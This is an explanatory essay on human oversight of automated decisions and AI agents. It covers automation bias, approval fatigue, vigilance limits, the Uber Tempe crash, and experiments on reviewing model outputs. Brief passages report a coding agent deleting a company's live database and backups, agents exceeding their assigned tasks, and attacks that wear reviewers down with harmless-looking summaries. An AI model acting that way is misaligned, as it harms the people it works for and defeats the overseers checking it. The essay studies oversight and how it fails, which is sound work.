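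The figures could also understate what the investigators did, because they include only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and omit anyone an investigator cleared. If investigators had received 40,000 cases and dismissed 17,000 as innocent mistakes, the table would not show the 17,000 people they spared a penalty. The table also omits frauds that investigators or the software missed.

In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A reversal therefore doesn't mean that the state owed the person money. The original fraud finding was still a serious error, because the penalty was for fraud.

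The comparison does show that an investigator's involvement was a weak safeguard in Michigan, since the agency later withdrew nearly half of the resulting findings. An interim report from May 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, helps explain why. In 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, which made it look as though the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This is much the same mistake as in Australia, and in Michigan the staff involved did not correct it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Another 15% of the reversals occurred because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could have done the first time.

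Correcting the cases was slow and expensive. Two years after it stopped the automated decisions, the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes a separate $20 million settlement that people had waited nearly nine years for. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges also reversed or modified 41% of the agency's other decisions that came before them. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions was probably lower.

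### Whether people decide better

Neither case compares people with an algorithm that works as intended. Researchers have been making that comparison since the 1950s, and the algorithms have usually performed better. A 2000 review of 136 studies, summarised in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that algorithms predicted human health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than people did, on average.

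For lending, the best evidence comes from a large US company that finances car loans for people with poor credit. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyses an experiment that the company began in 2013. The company randomly assigned each application either to its underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, or to software that made those decisions alone. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Because assignment was random, differences in the results should come from the decisions and not from the applicants.

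The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. Borrowers whose loans the software approved also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points from a base of about 23.5%, even though they paid slightly higher interest. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on riskier and more complicated ones, where one might have expected an experienced person to have the advantage.

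Some of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The company placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters, who earned commission and had to outbid other lenders, favoured risky borrowers just below that threshold. Jansen and colleagues showed at a 2021 conference that, among loans just below the threshold, those underwritten by the software had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those underwritten by people. A bank that returns decisions to its officers might avoid this problem by paying them differently. It would also be replacing a model that has just failed, whereas the car lender's software was working well.

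As usual in lending, nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, and Jansen and colleagues had no data on them. A lender can lower its default rate by turning away good borrowers along with bad ones. The underwriters and the software made roughly the same number of loans, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result, but we can't tell from the experiment which of them wrongly refused more people.

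Bail decisions have the same problem, because a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, partly solves this using data on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The method relies on some judges being stricter than others, although they see similar defendants.

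In a hypothetical example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers have records of how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. They use a model to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk and treat those ten as jailed, which leaves 80 released, the same number as the strict judge. If fewer of these 80 missed their court dates than of the strict judge's 80, the model's selection was better. The researchers can make this comparison without guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

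The model chose better than the judges. In a broader simulation, which required some assumptions about jailed defendants, it could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These estimates assume that a court follows the model completely. Judges may also have had aims other than predicting who would return.

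Not every algorithm does so well. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*. An economist writing for the World Economic Forum (2014) argued that loan officers could still be valuable even when an automated model had more than 700 pieces of data about each borrower. The average result across many studies is therefore a poor guide to any one model, especially one with a known fault. But it does suggest that a bank should measure how often its officers are wrong before assuming they are the safer choice.

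### Algorithm aversion

People do not always wait for such measurements before choosing a human over an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies to find out what triggers algorithm aversion, their name for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They saw the applications of real business students and had to predict how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw their own prediction, the model's and the correct answer. Others saw only their own results, only the model's or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten cases.

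The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the task involving the business students, and nearly twice as large in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Across the studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they were among the least likely to choose it. People who hadn't seen the model's results, and so hadn't seen it make mistakes, chose it more often.

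Confidence ratings suggest why people bet on the human over the model. They trusted the model less after seeing its errors, but seeing their own larger errors did not consistently reduce their confidence in themselves. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. The pattern also held when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

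The same researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' results on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Those who chose the adjustable model changed its predictions by less than 5 percentiles on average, and the group offered this option predicted more accurately than the group without it. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on how many people chose the model.

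Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2025 replication with a different task, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. About 51% chose to use a model when they could not adjust its predictions, compared with 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information, but the charts did not significantly affect their choice. For a bank that wants its officers to trust a repaired model again, limited control may therefore help more than an explanation. But the participants in these two experiments only read that the model was imperfect, a milder experience than watching it refuse good customers for a month.

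Other research suggests that the aversion is far from universal. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people judged answers to economic questions that they were told came from either human economists or AI chatbots, and they did not systematically favour the economists. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, in which researchers propose that people's preference for AI or humans depends on how capable they think the AI is and whether they feel the task needs personal treatment. High stakes may make the aversion worse. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm that clearly outperformed a human expert when the decision was especially important.

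### When distrust is sound

The researchers in the aversion experiments knew that the model was better, but organisations often don't know this after a real failure. The model in the experiments made ordinary errors at a steady rate, and its next ten predictions would be about as good as its last fifteen. An organisation that has just discovered a failure may not know how often its system is wrong or whether the errors will get worse, so a single mistake can be very informative.

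Suppose the bank's model normally gets 5% of decisions wrong, and its officers get 15% wrong. The bank has just installed an update, and from experience it puts the chance that the update broke something at 10%. A broken model would get half its decisions wrong. An auditor now picks one decision at random and finds that it is wrong. A broken model would produce this result far more often than a healthy one, so the chance that the model is broken rises from 10% to about 53%:

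0.10 × 0.50 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

The bank should now expect the model to get about 29% of its decisions wrong, roughly twice the officers' rate. On these figures, the bank is right to hand the work back to the officers, although the model had the better record until last week. If an engineer then shows that the update did no damage, the 5% estimate applies again, and staying with the officers would lead to more wrong decisions. So whether distrust is reasonable depends on what people know about the cause of an error as well as how many errors they have seen.

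Accuracy also doesn't matter when using the algorithm is unlawful. Even if Robodebt's averaging had given the right answer for 95% of recipients and officials had done worse by hand, the government would have had no legal basis for the debts and would have had to stop raising them that way.

Before switching back to the repaired model, a bank can gather better evidence than its officers' confidence. It can run the model in the background while the officers decide, without showing them its answers or feeding it theirs, and have an auditor examine the cases on which they disagree. The auditor can check whether each decision met the bank's lending standard, as with the original 20 refusals, but can't tell who would have repaid. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept that some will default.

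## People watching a running system

When the bank switches its repaired lending model back on, it will probably want someone to watch it. A supervisor on the loop costs much less than a team of loan officers, but the bank then depends on one person paying attention to a system that is nearly always right.

### The supervisor's task

Suppose the bank normally refuses 20% of self-employed applicants, but one day it refuses 35%. The supervisor has to notice the change, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it.

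Any of these steps can fail. If self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants and the screen shows only the overall refusal rate, that rate rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. A supervisor who notices the rise may be unable to tell a faulty update from an unusual run of weak applicants. A supervisor who diagnoses the problem correctly may still hesitate to hold up the letters after doing so last month for no good reason. The control may not work, or the letters may already have gone. Knight Capital failed at the first step, when staff ignored its router's warning emails.

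*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task. The supervisor has to receive signs of trouble in time, tell them apart from ordinary variation, and interpret them. That interpretation depends partly on what the supervisor expects and how serious they think a mistake would be. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a supervisor needs, drawn from earlier research: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which a tired or drunk supervisor lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

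Every step has to succeed. If the four steps are independent, a supervisor who gets each one right nine times in ten will get all four right about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why watching an automated system is harder than it looks, using examples mainly from industrial plants and some from aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators must do the rest, including handling any emergency the designers did not foresee.

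Operators lose practice while they watch an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new level of output smoothly and in few steps, while beginners kept overshooting the target. These skills fade without use, so operators who have spent years watching may perform like beginners when they take over. They also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

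Supervising a bank's lending model doesn't require manual skill, but Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. A former loan officer who supervises the model can draw on years of reading applications, but a successor who has only supervised cannot. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

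Operators who only watch a system also lack a detailed picture of what is happening at that moment, which researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study, reports a similar problem among people supervising AI agents on websites. Their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and one participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

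Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens, is also limited. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect unlikely faults. Making operators write down readings is no substitute, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

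Rare faults are especially hard to catch. Research on human monitoring shows that people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A more reliable system can still be safer, even if its supervisor misses a larger share of the faults. Suppose a repair cuts a bank's wrong refusals from 100 a month to 10, and the supervisor, who used to miss 20% of them, now misses 60%. The number missed still falls from 20 a month to 6. But the supervisor now catches only 4 a month instead of 80, for the same salary.

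Bainbridge's final difficulty is that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person could and takes more factors into account, even a supervisor who never gets bored cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer was used because human judgement was not good enough.

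### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

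| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

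The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not work out where she was going.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the car could brake or swerve violently if the software mistakenly detected a hazard. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could not avoid the crash within the braking limits Uber had set, so it sounded an alert and planned only to slow down gradually.

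The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber had also disabled a safeguard that didn't need an attentive operator. The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, with no help from the driver, and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome.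 But in a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK, a standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator was looking down from the start of the trip, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue, so the crash is not a clear example of vigilance fading over time. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because the operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's training covered pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but regarded it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system seldom fails.

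Uber could have done more to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, it had begun testing with one operator in each car instead of two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. When they did, in the year before the crash, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

### Seconds, orders and agents

A trading supervisor may have even less time than the operator in Tempe. Knight's router sent about 1,500 orders a second. If someone had recognised the fault instantly and pressed a working kill switch two seconds later, about 3,000 more orders would have gone out. A two-minute diagnosis would have let through about 180,000.

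AI agents usually take fewer actions, but a single action can do great damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task with an access token that PocketOS's hosting service had issued for managing domain names, but that also allowed deletion.

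In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants took an average of 142 seconds to approve or refuse 18 actions, or about eight seconds per action.

A rough upper limit on how many agents one person can follow is the time between checks on each agent divided by the time a check takes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds at a time, according to a summary of the company's usage data by the website jc-aiwiki. A person who spends eight seconds on each result could follow five such agents, with almost no time for anything else. If a proper check takes two minutes, the person can't keep up with even one. With two-minute checks once an hour, one person could cover 30 agents, but each would run unwatched for 58 minutes between checks.

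Actual practice fits the lower numbers. *ParallelPilot* (2026) observed people running several coding agents at once and found that five of them kept two to four sessions visible side by side. People often missed updates when they turned away, even briefly.

Lending gives supervisors more time. If the imaginary bank's model decides 400 applications in a seven-hour day, one supervisor has about a minute for each. That is enough to spot a strange refusal, but far less than the 40 minutes an officer needs to decide a case. Faas and colleagues gave experts even less time, with 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

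### Experiments with AI agents

Programming suits experiments on supervision because researchers can insert a known error and see who finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic test and a comment pointed out the error. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the test. The instructions had warned that passing did not prove the code correct.

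The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and about 6 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, but one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

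Real supervisors could well do worse. A third of the tasks contained a silent error and another third a visible one. No bank would knowingly run a system that failed so often, so its supervisors would have much less reason to expect an error in any given case.

Many coding agents ask the user to approve individual actions. This often leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

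Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. Testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax, and Hightower (2026) gives the same percentage. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their attention did fade, but they let through about 83% even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. Anthropic released these results when it made automated checking the default on several plans, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

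Users may miss so much at the start partly because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, they are trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. Another reason is that requests can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

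Yan's experiment avoided this problem by describing every action in plain language. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%. Not all of these approvals were oversights. Thirty of the 34 people allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the share falls to 32%.

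*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, so a system that asks five times will get more careful answers than one that asks 300 times. Yan's results give this idea little support. Another group set general rules in advance, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't clean, because their own rules determined which requests they saw.

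Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. Google DeepMind has anticipated attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

People can still contribute something that the agents lack. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors in three experiments. The agents often found problems in code and logs, but the person could check whether the results made physical sense. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own.

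With experience, users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In effect, they shift from approving steps in advance to monitoring the agent as it runs. That could be a better use of their attention, but interrupting more often doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

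### Which remedies work

Alarms have the best evidence of the common remedies. Participants in the programming experiment readily identified errors when a failed test and a comment exposed them, but missed most of the errors that nothing flagged. Timing also matters. Uber's alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, while in Volvo's simulations the factory warning sounded 2.5 seconds before. But alarms can catch only faults that somebody anticipated, and they can fail. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but warned that too many flashing lights confuse people.

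An alarm can also monitor the supervisor. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert operators who look away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB approved of the cameras but reported no measurement of their effect. Such a camera might reveal little in an office, since Dissanayake and colleagues found no gaze pattern that reliably distinguished people who caught an error from people who missed it.

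Requests could also be clearer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing users an action's consequences and whether they can reverse it. This should help users understand obscure commands, but the participants in Yan's experiment had plain descriptions and still let many actions through.

Mackworth's half-hour limit is a reason to keep shifts short. Covering a US trading day of six and a half hours would take 13 half-hour stints, shared between at least two people. After the crash, Uber set a much looser limit of four hours in the driver's seat per shift, again with no measurement of its effect. Breaks would probably help people approving an agent's commands only a little, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

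Takeover drills help with diagnosis and action more than with noticing. Uber's training did not help an operator who was looking at a phone. Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basics, but fast reactions require a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, she wanted training to focus on general strategies. The bank could apply her advice on manual practice by having its supervisor decide a few applications each week without seeing the model's answers. Bainbridge gives reasons for drills but reports no trial of them.

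Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to artificially raise a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

The programming experiment offers some clues about planted faults, though it did not test them as a remedy. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If a visible failure sharpens attention, the effect seems to wear off very quickly.

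Feedback looks more promising. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that went without feedback.

Even if planted faults don't make anyone more alert, they are useful for measuring how many errors supervisors catch. Suppose the bank creates 50 fictitious applicants whom the model wrongly refuses, and the supervisor stops 20 of the refusal letters. The bank then knows that the supervisor catches about 40% of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points. Asking supervisors how well they are doing is a poor alternative, given how confident the programmers were about the errors they missed.

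None of this helps when the damage is done before a person can react. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

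## People reviewing individual decisions

A bank can also have loan officers review the model's decisions before they take effect, which makes speed less of a problem. But officers can improve a decision only by overriding it, and their overrides raise accuracy only if they correct more decisions than they spoil.

### When an override helps

Suppose the model and an officer working alone both decide the same 1,000 applications. The model decides 90% of them correctly and the officer 80%. Their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to make a mistake on applications the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

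| | Officer right | Officer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The officer and the model disagree on 260 applications. If the officer overrides the model every time, the officer corrects 80 wrong decisions and reverses 180 correct ones. The bank ends up with 800 correct decisions, the same number it would get from the officer alone, but it has also paid for the model.

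The officer therefore has to choose which disagreements to act on. If errors are independent, an override is more likely to help than to harm only when the officer is more likely than the model to be right about that application. An officer who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve its decisions, provided they know when they are right. Suppose the officer feels sure about half the applications and is right about 98% of those. Overriding the model only in these cases corrects 49 decisions and spoils 9, so accuracy rises to 94%. If the officer feels just as sure but is right only 85% of the time, the same policy corrects about 43 decisions and spoils about 68, and accuracy falls to 87.5%.

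How often a reviewer must be right when overriding a model depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrongly granted loan costs three times as much as a wrongly refused one, an officer who turns refusals into approvals has to be right at least three times in four to avoid a net loss. The officer can also catch fewer of the model's errors if both tend to go wrong on the same applications, perhaps because the bank trained both on its old decisions.

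### Two forms of automation bias

In practice, the officer usually sees the model's answer before forming an opinion, which can lead to automation bias. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when an officer signs a wrong refusal despite a payslip in the file that disproves it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer skips a file that the model didn't flag and so overlooks a forged payslip.

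The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. All the students knew the gauges were always right, and those with the aid knew it could be wrong. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another 6.

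Students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges or the map contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

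On average, the students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They followed it despite underestimating its reliability, so blind faith in the computer doesn't explain their errors very well, and a warning that the system makes mistakes is unlikely to be much of a safeguard. The aid was still worth having despite the errors it caused, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

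Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough evidence of one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A bank officer asked to record why they agreed with the model could likewise sincerely report a check that never took place.

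Some obvious remedies have disappointing results. In another simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two people working together made omission and commission errors as often as one person alone. Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) suggest this may be because "over-reliance" covers several different mechanisms, and training addresses only some of them. People can learn to question an instruction on the screen, but they have nothing to question when the system fails to give one.

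The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. If an officer can approve the model's decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to override it, the bank should expect fewer overrides for that reason alone.

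### Experiments with forecasts

Lending and bail decisions require forecasts, unlike pressing a button when a gauge turns red, where anyone can see the right answer. Reviewers making these forecasts also have trouble judging how much to trust the model. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen recruited people through an online marketplace for small jobs. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases with known outcomes.

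Some participants worked alone and others saw a statistical model's estimate. One group had to give their own estimate before seeing the model's, and could then revise it. Another saw the model's estimate and learned the true outcome after each case. Perfect forecasts would score 1, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
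| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who decided first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw it and learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The model's estimate usually helped participants, but no group did as well as the model. Participants could not judge the model's accuracy or their own. In nine of ten combinations of task and condition, they did not rely on the model more when its estimates were better. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the estimate did not significantly change accuracy.

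The participants also used the estimates differently for black and white defendants. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people working alone did, participants who simply saw its estimate moved about half of the way towards it if the defendant was black, but only 12% if the defendant was white. That gap fell from 38 percentage points to 7 when participants decided before seeing the estimate.

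These participants were weak reviewers, though. About 32% of the defendants violated their release terms and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. A person who ignored every file and answered "30%" each time would have scored about 0.78 on the defendants and 0.81 on the borrowers, slightly better than the participants who saw the model's estimate without deciding first. An experienced loan officer might do better because they have a rough idea of how many borrowers default.

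*Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, summarises a Swiss experiment that looked more closely at the changes reviewers make. In 2021 the researchers asked 292 university students to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose human advice that almost matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

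When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. Participants were also less likely to adjust advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust badly wrong advice, they tended to change it by less.

Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people predicted more accurately when they could adjust a model, which seems to conflict with this result. But the two experiments had different alternatives to the model. Dietvorst's participants could fall back on their own, worse predictions, so anything that persuaded them to use the model improved accuracy. In the Swiss experiment, the alternative was as good as the model, so greater use of the model did not make up for the harmful adjustments. A bank may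 therefore benefit from letting its officers slightly change a good model's answers if they would otherwise ignore it, but this may only add errors if they already use the model.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each difference in performance into standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

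The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that required a choice between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan. They showed a gain on tasks like writing, but it could have been due to chance.

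Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. If the AI and people made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the birds, so people must have picked the right answer in most disagreements. The same calculation for hotel reviews gives 88%, well above the 69% that people achieved with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

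Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI, but newer systems have not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed experiments with generative AI from 420 papers, a much larger set than in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so individual figures may contain errors. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

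The evidence on whether explanations help is less settled. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Studies that use explanations may also differ in other ways, so the 2026 result justifies testing explanations directly but not yet relying on them.

A bank should be careful about applying these averages after a failure. The better of people and AI is a demanding standard for comparison, and a bank that has just found 20 wrong refusals may not know which is better. Its model could easily be more accurate than the officers on salaried applicants but less accurate on the self-employed. Review might then make decisions worse for salaried applicants and better for the self-employed.

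### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Experienced officials might do better than students and online workers, particularly when their decisions have real consequences. The most careful test is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which analysed bail hearings in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

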